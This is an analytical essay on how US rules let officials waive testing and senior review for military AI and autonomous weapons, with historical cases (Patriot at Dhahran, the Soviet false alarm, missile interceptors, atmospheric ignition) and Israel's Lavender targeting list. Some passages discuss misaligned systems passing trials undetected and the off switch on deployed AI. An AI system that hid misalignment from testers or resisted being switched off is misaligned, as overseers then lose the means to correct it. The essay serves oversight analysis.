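The U.S. Code's *Procedures for urgent acquisition and deployment of capabilities* (section 3601 of the title on the armed forces) grants the power to waive testing laws.

1. The secretary or deputy secretary determines in writing that the armed forces urgently need a capability. The usual ground is a documented deficiency that has caused combat casualties or is likely to. A deficiency that could cost lives in a current or expected operation also qualifies, as do some cyber attacks.
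2. The secretary names a senior official to deploy the capability as quickly as possible, with the goal of awarding a contract within 15 days.
3. That official may waive "any provision of law or regulation" on research, development, testing and evaluation that, in the official's written judgement, "would unnecessarily impede" the work.

The process must still include an operational assessment that follows procedures set by the Pentagon's independent testing office, and whoever decides on deployment must be told about any deficiency. But the process must not require a deficiency to be "the determining factor in deciding whether to deploy the capability".

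This wording forbids an automatic veto, but an official may still decide that a fault is too dangerous to deploy the weapon. The break-even rule supports letting an official decide for most faults, since the right choice depends on how many lives the weapon would save. This is riskier for a fault that could kill thousands, because an official under pressure may underestimate the risk of a rare accident that a fixed rule would have prevented. The deficiencies that assessors must report are failures to meet the original requirements, so they would have none to report for a misaligned system that met every requirement in its trials.

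Congress limits the power mainly by capping spending and requiring notices. Each notice must identify the capability, its expected cost and the source of the money, but it doesn't have to list the tests that officials waived or the faults that assessors found. A December 2023 law also lets the army, navy and air force departments use the same waiver for up to a year to exploit a new technology, if the secretary approves. They must show a compelling national security need, but the law doesn't require an attack on the country or a threat of one.

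### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires an additional check for weapons that can choose and attack targets with no further human action. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. They verify, among other things, that its design minimises the probability and consequences of failure. The directive also allows for the danger of holding fire, since it explains that minimising failures does not mean reducing risk "by never engaging targets".

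These officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent military need or set a time limit on waivers, and Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. But the waiver covers only the senior review. A separate section on testing, which calls for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", applies whichever procurement route the weapon takes. An official acting under section 3601 could perhaps waive the testing section too, if it counts as a regulation.

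Many air defence systems need no waiver, because the directive exempts them from the senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they fire at objects and not at people. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, such systems have existed for decades and other reviews are enough to make them safe. This argument is reasonable for a gun that follows hand-written rules, but weaker for a system that runs on a newly trained model. The exemption probably would not cover Golden Dome, because it is a national shield rather than a local defence. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, probably including planning software such as Claude.

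In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. Given how much the directive exempts, the first explanation seems at least as likely. President Trump ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

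### Wartime reasoning before an attack

In an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (9 January 2026), Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made a much broader case for speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. AI researchers would take it to mean whether a model pursues its operators' goals, but officials also use the word for agreement between offices, and the sentence comes from a paragraph about the speed of deployment. On either reading, Hegseth ranked the two risks for the whole department, without distinguishing a chatbot that drafts letters from software that helps direct fire.

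Hegseth also told his staff to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". The memo came out before the war with Iran and does not depend on any particular attack. The argument for keeping a doubtful system running assumes that the state is actually under attack, and Hegseth replaced that assumption with an instruction to act as if it were. In the invented example, a defender at peace who uses the wartime threshold of 10% will keep the system on at a 2% suspicion. The expected loss is then 3.6 lives a day instead of 0.2, or about 1,240 more expected deaths in a year of peace.

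Hegseth's supporters can reply that armed forces cannot learn to use a new system in the first hours of a war, and that having one may deter an attack. Readiness and deterrence both count toward B, the daily benefit of a sound system, even in peacetime. In the example, they would have to raise B from 0.2 to about 3.7 lives a day to justify keeping the system on. That is possible, but testing also does the least harm in peacetime, so a ministry that acts as if it were at war gives up its best chance to find out whether the system is sound. The ministry can also train crews on a new system without giving the system authority to fire.

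The memo groups testing and certification with the policies that slow fielding. It sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who put the missile question to Anthropic, is responsible for the board. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board could apparently waive even the testing rules that the directive's own waiver leaves in place. The memo does not require an emergency or a written estimate of the risk before the board grants a waiver.

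Hegseth also wants suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this "a primary procurement criterion". The target leaves testers a month at most. It could conflict with Directive 3000.09, which requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms change substantially. If a supplier replaced the model inside such a weapon every month, officials would have to repeat the review each time or decide that the change was not substantial. The 30-day criterion would push them towards the second option.

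### The president's assurance standard

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reliable system performs without failure under given conditions, and a robust one keeps performing outside the conditions its designers intended. Steerability, which is close to alignment, means that people can shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability means that they can monitor and correct it.

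The president therefore requires agencies to assure something close to the quality that Hegseth had told his staff to accept in imperfect form, at least as an AI researcher would naturally read him. Officials can probably satisfy both men, because NSPM-11 does not specify how often or how badly a system may fail before it stops being reliable enough.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, takes the standard to mean that agencies must test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. In a separate assessment in the same piece, Michael Horowitz, who once ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, sees more continuity with President Biden's AI memo than change, but questions whether anyone trusts this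 White House to carry out the policy. Small Wars Journal notes that NSPM-11 keeps its predecessor's language on human accountability but discards its layers of review before deployment. Those reviews had given the language much of its force.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) object in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that NSPM-11 names no office to do the assurance work and provides no money for it. Their objection is largely fair. The memo does direct officials to draft standard testing methods within 120 days, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for testing each system.

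NSPM-11 is much stricter about suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, including one that no supplier may be able to disable a system the forces depend on. An agency head may make an exception for at most a year and must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The rules on testing and review set no comparable limit on waivers.

| What officials may set aside | Who decides | Stated condition | Stated time limit |
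|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations on testing | A senior official whom the secretary names | Written finding of urgent need | None on the waiver, though some funding for upkeep stops after two years |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | The deputy secretary | "Urgent military need" | None |
| Requirements that do not come from a statute | The Barrier Removal Board | None | None |
| The order to end a supplier's contract | The head of the agency | The contract is necessary for national security | One year |

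### Logging the risk of inaction

Hegseth has applied the same reasoning to defences against drones. In a memo of 28 September, he told reviewers to treat delay in handling counter-drone requests as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). He issued a corrected copy on 5 November. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

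Delay has done damage here. In January the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2026) called for immediate attention to the protection of American bases from drones. A later Department of War article quotes the inspector general's finding that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left critical installations exposed. Safety reviewers may also be too cautious, as critics say drug regulators have been. A log of delays could help correct that.

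Acting also carries risks. Some bases are near large cities and airports, where counter-drone measures raise concerns about civilian safety (DefenseScoop, 2026). Vincent's two articles mention no requirement to record a "risk of action" with each approval. The closest thing is the task force's collection of hazard assessments and approved safety measures. These describe what a weapon might do, but don't necessarily show who approved the weapon despite the hazard or what happened afterwards.

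Other records cover part of the gap. The Department of Defense's directive requires monitoring and data collection after autonomous weapons enter service. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", but its published text never uses the term again or assigns anyone to log incidents. The most complete proposal comes from Congress. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also write the senior review into law, so the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

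Without such a repository, an official who approves every request has no risks on file, while one who refuses a tenth of them accumulates recorded risks even if every refusal was right. The paperwork then reinforces the one-sided feedback that commanders already get from experience. The January memo's measures of success are similarly biased. They track speed of deployment, usage and effect on the mission, and future funding depends mainly on the last two. A popular model with a rare and dangerous fault would score well until the fault appeared.

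### Is falling behind the greater danger?

Supporters of the Pentagon's approach hold that the greatest danger is technological inferiority. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate among Harvard students in which one team made this case. The team argued that moving first is the best deterrent, and that a decisive lead could matter so much in competition between great powers that the United States cannot wait for legislation. It concluded that an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. The opposing team replied that speed alone does not produce security, which also depends on governance, clear authority and reliable supplies. The organisers assigned the sides, so the speakers did not necessarily believe the cases they made.

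The argument from inferiority makes B very large because B then includes the outcome of a whole rivalry, not just of one night's missile attack. But a waiver usually determines how soon a state fields a model, say one month after release instead of three, rather than whether it gets AI at all. The relevant benefit is the value of having the model two months earlier, and the lead over a rival may be small if the model doesn't work.

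Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to using a race with China as a reason to lower safety standards. They distinguish risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, above which someone must act to reduce the risk. Their model is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had helped build the atomic bomb. During the Cold War, he recommended that nuclear power cause no more than about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life. He thought engineers in a democracy should measure risks and leave the public and its representatives to decide which ones to accept.

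Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations now make that decision themselves. They say these groups have replaced engineering terms with looser ones. A safety case used to be a structured argument, with evidence, that a system was acceptably safe for a specific use, but some AI companies' frameworks now use the term for a claim about a model's general capabilities, with no numerical threshold to meet. They expect this to produce military systems that fail more often and are easier to attack, which would weaken the United States against China.

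This criticism only partly fits the American waivers. Congress passed section 3601 and a cabinet secretary wrote the January memo, so technologists did not make these decisions alone. But Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a threshold is missing. In ranking the two risks, Hegseth sets no level of danger at which a model would be too unsafe to field.

A fixed threshold has its own weakness in war, when every option may exceed it. Suppose that 10 million people in the invented example are exposed to both the raids and the possible accident. At a 2% suspicion, keeping the system on leads to about 1,300 expected deaths a year from its own faults, or 1.3 per 10,000 people. Switching to the fallback leads to 14,600 deaths a year from raids, or almost 15 per 10,000. Both rates exceed Starr's limit, so it provides no basis for choosing between them. In peace, with one day of attack in every hundred,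 the fallback meets the limit and the doubtful system does not, which agrees with the break-even rule.

Khlaaf and Myers West also regard alignment as a distraction, because it rests on hypothetical scenarios and concerns a system's intent instead of the hazards it creates. They and Hegseth both appear to give alignment little weight, though they want opposite policies. Researchers have since measured misaligned behaviour in experiments, so the scenarios are less hypothetical than they were in 2025. The point about hazards still holds, because a model can do well on a general alignment test and yet be unsafe in a particular battery.

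Kane and Chaudhry accept much of the case for speed. They call the removal of old barriers long overdue, and they would give new models provisional security clearance to run on military networks. But they object that the Pentagon deploys AI faster than it can evaluate it. The operational assessment still required under a section 3601 waiver follows procedures set by the independent testing office, whose staff Hegseth cut roughly in half in May 2025. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Arms Control Association says the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

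Meanwhile the demand for testing has grown. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies that may supply advanced AI to its most secret networks from one to eight. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee, but Kane and Chaudhry found in August that the Pentagon had missed the deadlines and set up none of them. In the latest public test results, from 2024, the Maven targeting system correctly identified 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and nobody outside the programme knows whether the gap has closed.

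These facts are better evidence that the Pentagon doesn't know p than that p is high. They also suggest that a waiver is often the wrong remedy for delay. If a test is slow because too few people can run it, hiring more testers saves time without losing the evidence, as a waiver would. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* also identifies the lack of proper evaluation as the core problem in the Pentagon's rapid adoption of AI.

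### International commitments

The main international check is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article contains no exception for war or urgency, but it sets no procedure or minimum length for the review, so a state in a hurry can carry out a short one and still comply. Ukraine is a party to the protocol and still has this duty, even though it has sped up weapons approvals during the war.

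The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The Department of Defense's directive requires a legal review whenever the armed forces buy or modify an autonomous weapon. The waiver for urgent military need removes senior officials' duty to confirm that lawyers have finished the review, but the review itself is still required.

In a legal review, lawyers decide whether a weapon is lawful, not whether it is reliable or aligned, though the questions overlap. Humanitarian law forbids weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military target, and a lawyer can judge an AI weapon on that point only with evidence of how it behaves. If an official has waived the tests, the lawyer may have little evidence besides the supplier's description, which can make the legal review meaningless even though no one has formally waived it.

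The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, deals more directly with unintended behaviour. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though it is not binding. Under one clause, they should adopt safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Directive 3000.09 has almost the same wording.

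The clause has no wartime exception and doesn't need one, because it requires only that states be able to switch a system off. It does not say how much unintended behaviour should prompt them to do so. A commander could leave a misbehaving system on throughout a war and still comply, as long as the off switch worked. The White House's memo bars American forces from using AI that a supplier can disable without the government's approval. That prevents a company from shutting down a defence in the middle of a raid, but it leaves the decision to shut one down entirely to officials who are instructed to favour keeping systems in use.

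## What happened when states relied on doubtful defence systems before modern AI?

Armed forces had to decide how much doubt to accept in automated defences long before they used modern AI. In 1991 an American missile battery in Saudi Arabia kept running with a software fault that the army already knew about, and 28 soldiers died. The Soviet Union kept a flawed missile warning system on duty through the 1980s, and in 2002 the United States ordered interceptors into service before it had finished testing them. By contrast, the physicists who designed the first atomic bomb tried to rule out a feared disaster before anyone detonated a bomb. The worry in all four cases was an error or a physical accident, so the cases are evidence about unreliable systems, not misaligned ones.

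### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, a Patriot air defence unit guarding the air base there, did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

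1. The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment it started up, and stored the count as a whole number.
2. To predict a missile's path, it converted the count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has an endless string of digits, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the string short. Each tenth of a second came out about a ten-millionth of a second too small.
3. The shortfall grew with running time. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, it was about 0.34 seconds.
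4. Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, it checked a small region of sky, called the range gate, where the computer expected the missile to appear next. GAO's figures imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second, so 0.34 seconds moved the range gate by 687 metres. The radar looked in the wrong place and could not track the Scud.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
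|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that programmers had improved the time conversion in some parts of the software but not in others. The battery was therefore comparing an accurate time with an inaccurate one. Its predictions depended on the interval between the two times, so an error that affected both equally would have cancelled out.

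The army had known about the fault for two weeks. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. The shift grew in proportion to time, so it would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and Patriot could then no longer track a Scud. Army officials did not work this out. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual, because engineers had designed Patriot to run for a few hours in one place and then move.

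Officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that very long run times could shift the range gate, but they didn't say how long was too long. Alpha Battery began its last continuous run at about that time. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because arranging wartime transport took time.

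The crew could have removed the error without waiting for the software fix by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have interrupted cover for less than five minutes a day, but nobody had told the crew how quickly the error became serious.

Fear of losing protection did affect an earlier decision. American commanders refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they thought the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. This avoided a small risk of interruption but left them without evidence of a much larger risk, the fault that Israeli commanders found by using recorders.

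Patriot might have missed even with an accurate clock. A second GAO report, *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of Patriot's engagements during the war. The clock error kept the battery from engaging, but it is unclear how many of the 28 soldiers killed would have been saved by a working battery.

### The Soviet satellites that saw sunlight as missiles

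A missile warning system can lead a government to fire its weapons, even though the system cannot fire anything itself. Soviet leaders feared a surprise American nuclear strike and wanted satellites that would detect missiles at launch, so that Soviet forces could retaliate before the missiles landed. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that such a plan leaves little or no time to recognise a false alarm, and so requires "an unprecedented degree of reliability".

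The satellites fell far short of that. The Soviet Union launched the first 13 between 1972 and 1979, and only seven of them worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge that would destroy it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

The Soviet military accepted the system for limited service in 1978 anyway. One satellite could watch the American missile fields for only about six hours a day, so continuous cover needed four, but for most of the limited-service period no more than two were working. Until 1981 they could not see the operational missile bases from their orbits, and Podvig thinks they were probably watching test launches in California. By 1982 seven satellites were in place and the military put the system on full combat duty, although the software problems continued.

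Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. David Hoffman, a journalist who interviewed Petrov, reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Petrov knew the system was not fully developed, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and had no confirmation from ground radars. The alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds, which the software could not distinguish from rocket exhaust.

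It is hard to say how close the alarm came to causing a war. In Hoffman's account, much depended on Petrov. Podvig mentions the alarm only briefly and argues that satellite warning had a rather limited role in Soviet nuclear operations. Planners wanted the system to detect a massive attack, not isolated launches, so they had little reason to trust an alert about five missiles. The radars also worked on different physical principles, so they provided an independent check. The alarm alone would therefore probably not have led to a launch. But it came at a very tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and a less sceptical officer could have reported it to his superiors as real.

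Petrov's doubt about the warning system was a safeguard. The harm a faulty warning system can do (H in the break-even rule) depends on how readily people act on its reports, so the same fault would have been more dangerous in a system with a better reputation.

The Soviet Union kept the satellites in service. In 1984 it began adding satellites in geostationary orbit as a continuous backup, and design changes raised the average working life from about 20 months to 40. The system reached full strength in 1987 and mostly stayed there until 1996. In May 2001 a fire at the control centre cut contact with all four remaining satellites, and the centre did not resume operations until August. Russia relied almost entirely on its radars that summer without disaster, but a quiet period in peacetime is a weak test of a backup.

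### American interceptors fielded before their tests

On 17 December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would start operating a defence against long-range missiles in 2004. Its main part, now called Ground-based Midcourse Defense, uses rockets in Alaska and California. Each releases a "kill vehicle" that steers itself into an incoming warhead in space. Nobody was attacking the United States with such missiles, but the country had no other defence against them.

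The White House's *President Announces Progress in Missile Defense Capabilities* (2002) calls the first interceptors modest but says they will add to American security. President Bush cited the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the danger of hostile states or terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. The Acronym Institute's *President Bush Announcement on Missile Defence Deployments, December 17* reproduces Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's answers at a briefing the same day, where reporters asked about North Korea's missiles. He said a limited defence was "better than nothing", that it would deter enemies to the extent that it worked, and that the armed forces would learn by using it. He cited the Predator drone, which American forces had flown in Afghanistan before its testing was complete.

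The system's weaknesses were public. Its interceptors had missed in three of eight tests, most recently six days before the announcement. Arms Control Today's *Bush to Deploy 'Modest' Missile Defense in 2004* quotes Senator Carl Levin's objection that the decision "violates common sense" by deploying systems before anyone had shown they worked. In August 2000, the Pentagon's director of operational testing had advised that the results supported further development but not deployment, and had made 50 recommendations for better tests.

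Auditors kept finding problems as the deadline approached. According to the American Physical Society, GAO reported in 2003 that only two of the system's ten critical technologies were mature. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) lists further problems.

- No component had flown in a test in the form in which the Pentagon would deploy it.
- A radar in Alaska on which the system would depend would not take part in a flight test before the deadline.
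- In every intercept test so far, the target had carried a transponder that helped the testers track it.
- The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, had cut the number of flight tests planned up to 2005 from 19 to 12.

The agency also planned no operational testing before the system entered service. The law clearly required such testing before full-rate production, but the Pentagon had not decided on full-rate production, so it could field the first interceptors without a waiver. The agency told the auditors that it had added work on quality and reliability. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' recommendations but noted that the programme had changed since 2000.

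Rumsfeld's "better than nothing" argument is reasonable under the break-even rule. There was no fallback to give up, and an interceptor that hits its target in space is unlikely to endanger an airliner. If H is close to zero, even a poor defence is worth switching on. But early fielding had other drawbacks. The Washington Times (2012) quotes GAO's criticism that fielding a system before finishing its development is "a high-risk strategy", and reports that once a design flaw had come to light, the bill for this system's flight tests rose from $236 million to $1 billion. A leader who trusts an unproven defence might also take risks they would otherwise avoid.

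Learning by use also went more slowly than Rumsfeld suggested. The programme attempted eight intercepts in the three years or so before the announcement, but only 13 in the 21 years after it, or about one every 19 months. In the first two of those 13, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to launch. By the end of 2023, the programme had hit its target in 12 of 21 attempts, or 57%. The hit rate was 63% before the announcement and 54% afterwards, but the later tests were more demanding and there were too few tests to show a decline.

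Even these totals are open to dispute. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* rejects one of the official successes, a 2006 test. The latest hit, announced in the Missile Defense Agency's *FTG-12 (Flight Test Ground-Based Midcourse Defense-12)* (2023), was against an intermediate-range missile, not an intercontinental one.

Commanders can improve the odds by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each had an independent 57% chance of hitting, the chance that at least one of four would hit is 1 − 0.43⁴, or about 97%. But the interceptors share designs and sensors, so all four might miss for the same reason.

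Official assessments have improved slowly. Isaacs (2016), in *GAO Issues Blistering Report on National Missile Defense*, quotes the auditors' finding that flight tests had still not shown that the system could defend the country against the current threat. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the Pentagon testing office's report for the year to September 2025, is more favourable. It concludes that the system has demonstrated a capability against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided that all supporting sensors are working.

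DOT&E also reports that flight tests often aim to demonstrate one new feature instead of reproducing realistic combat. Testers are still asking for realistic tests more than two decades after a president cited an urgent threat to field the system early. DOT&E adds that the Missile Defense Agency has stopped funding a simulation needed to fully assess the wider defence network. The agency still works under the special procurement rules that Rumsfeld granted in 2002. A replacement interceptor is in development, but *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that motor problems delayed it by 18 months.

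### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists under Robert Oppenheimer met in Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough for the reaction to spread and burn the whole atmosphere.

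Whether it could spread depended on a comparison of two rates. Fusion would add energy to the hot air while radiation carried energy away, and the reaction would die out if the losses were larger. Another member of the group, Hans Bethe, soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first estimate and concluded that ignition was practically impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the full argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), using a ratio that they called the safety factor:

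safety factor = (rate of energy loss) / (rate of energy gain).

A reaction can spread only if the safety factor falls below 1. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately assumed that nitrogen would react very readily, and still found that the factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. The factor's lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could reach. The report concluded that nobody could reasonably expect the reaction to spread, but recommended more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. It was finished a year after the first bomb test, so it could not have been the basis for the decision to go ahead.

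Arthur Compton led the project's work in Chicago. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), he recalled agreeing with Oppenheimer in 1942 that nobody must ever make the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. It would be better, he wrote, to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published an interview with him in 1959, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance turned out to be slightly lower.

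There are good reasons to doubt that this was ever a formal rule. The number comes from an interview 17 years after the event, in Buck's words, and Compton had not given it in his memoir three years earlier. No known wartime document sets such a limit. The published calculation produced a ratio of energies, and its safety factor of 1.6 can't be converted into a probability of three in a million. Bethe later maintained that the calculation had ruled out the danger altogether. Compton's memoir is decent evidence that the physicists took the question seriously and thought some risks too great even to prevent a Nazi victory, but the threshold may be a later embellishment.

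A limit of three in a million would have been strict if only the people alive in 1945 counted. There were about 2.3 billion of them, so that chance of killing everyone amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths. The Second World War killed roughly 27,000 people on an average day, so on those figures, a bomb that shortened the war by six hours would have justified the risk. Anyone who also counts the generations that would never have been born would set the limit far lower.

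The calculation behind a tiny estimate of risk can also be wrong, as Ord and colleagues warned. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. The larger explosion exposed islanders and a Japanese fishing crew to radioactive fallout. Earlier physicists were right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the air, but Castle Bravo shows that experts can leave an important reaction out of a calculation.

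The precaution also required little sacrifice. They did the calculation while work on the bomb continued, and the result allowed them to carry on, so they never had to choose between stopping and risking a German bomb. Germany had already surrendered by the time of the first test in July 1945.

### Why four cases give no rate

The argument for keeping a doubtful system on rests on the premise that the state would otherwise have no protection while someone investigates. None of these cases fits that premise closely.

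| Case | Who knew of the doubt | What reducing the risk would have required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot at Dhahran | The project office in detail, users only vaguely | A restart of 60 to 90 seconds every few hours | The battery did not engage a Scud, and 28 people died |
| Soviet satellites | Engineers, the military and the duty officer | Waiting for radars to confirm an alert | A false alarm, but no launch |
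| American interceptors | Congress and the public | Later fielding, with no attack under way | No use in combat |
| Atmospheric ignition | A small group of physicists | Calculations alongside the main work | The tests did not ignite the air |

Dhahran comes closest to the case of keeping a doubtful system running under attack, since Scuds were arriving and a longer shutdown might have let one through. But the army's worst mistake was not telling the crew what it knew. Petrov had learned from working with his system that it made mistakes, and he used that knowledge within minutes. The American government fielded its interceptors even though everyone knew about the missing tests. Knowing about a fault seems to have helped most when the person who knew could act at once, though two incidents are a weak basis for a general rule.

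The outcomes are also weak evidence of whether each decision was right. The 1983 alarm was a near miss, and people tend to find near misses more reassuring than they should. Compton reportedly refused to risk mankind even to defeat the Nazis. His refusal sets a limit on any plea of supreme emergency, but the physicists never had to act on it.

These four cases were chosen because they are well documented, and whether a case is documented depends partly on its outcome. Congress asked GAO to investigate Dhahran because soldiers had died. The 1983 alarm remained secret until after the Soviet Union collapsed. A battery that ran for weeks with a harmless fault, or a crew that switched off a working system and came to no harm, would rarely lead to an inquiry.

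An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose states kept 1,000 doubtful systems running and ten caused disasters. If good records survive for nine of the ten disasters but only ten of the 990 uneventful cases, a historian will find disaster in nine of 19 documented cases, or 47%, when the true rate is 1%. Secrecy can lower the figure, because armed forces sometimes hide their worst failures.

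## How much doubt about AI have states at war accepted since 2022?

Israel, Ukraine and the United States have all used AI in war since 2022 despite doubts about it. Less evidence is available on these cases than on Dhahran or the American interceptors, because the fighting is recent and much of the record is still secret. Israeli officers reportedly accepted an error rate they had measured. Ukraine buys weapons whose faults it expects to find at the front. The Pentagon kept using a model after warning its commanders that the model was dangerous.

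### Israel's list of suspected militants

The main account of Lavender, an Israeli target-listing program, is Yuval Abraham's article *'Lavender'* (2024) in +972 Magazine. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the program gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it listed about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Because Lavender helped choose people to attack, the relevant errors are marking a civilian as a militant and overlooking a militant, rather than missing an intercept.

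The officers said that the army approved the lists for general use about two weeks after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. After the approval, officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind each name.

The Israeli military denied much of this, and other evidence bears on only part of the dispute.

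| Question | Anonymous officers | The Israeli military | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did software pick out militants? | It scored nearly everyone and listed those above a cut-off | It was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and the army uses no AI that identifies militants | An intelligence colonel said in a 2023 talk that his unit had used machine learning to find new suspects in 2021 |
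| Did people check each name? | For about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man | Analysts must examine each target independently | None that settles the question |
| How many civilians could officers put at risk to kill a junior militant? | Up to 15 or 20 | Officers weigh the expected harm separately for each strike | The New York Times reported an order of 7 October that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike |

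The Guardian reported the colonel's talk in April 2024. He also said that people made the final decisions, which fits the military's account. The two sides may be describing the same software, since a database can hold scores for analysts to use. They disagree about how much checking the analysts did. The talk makes it likely that Israel had a scoring tool of this kind, but the 90% figure and the 20-second check come only from the officers' testimony. The military does not appear to have published the sample or any later audit.

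Even if the figure is right, it is easy to read too much into it. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could be anywhere between about 87% and 93% by chance alone, and a list of 37,000 names would include roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people with no tie to Hamas. Being affiliated with Hamas also doesn't make someone a fighter, because Hamas ran Gaza's government and police.

The figure also applies only to the cut-off that staff used when they drew the sample. The officers said that the cut-off moved, and that a broader definition of a militant brought in police officers and civil defence workers. In a hypothetical case, 90% of the first 25,000 names are correct, and commanders then lower the cut-off to add 12,000 more, of which only 60% are correct. The number of wrong names rises from 2,500 to 7,300, and accuracy over the whole list falls to about 80%. The approval would then rest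 on a figure that no longer described the list in use. The 20-second check would hardly help, since it confirms only that the target is a man and so catches only cases where the program has marked a woman.

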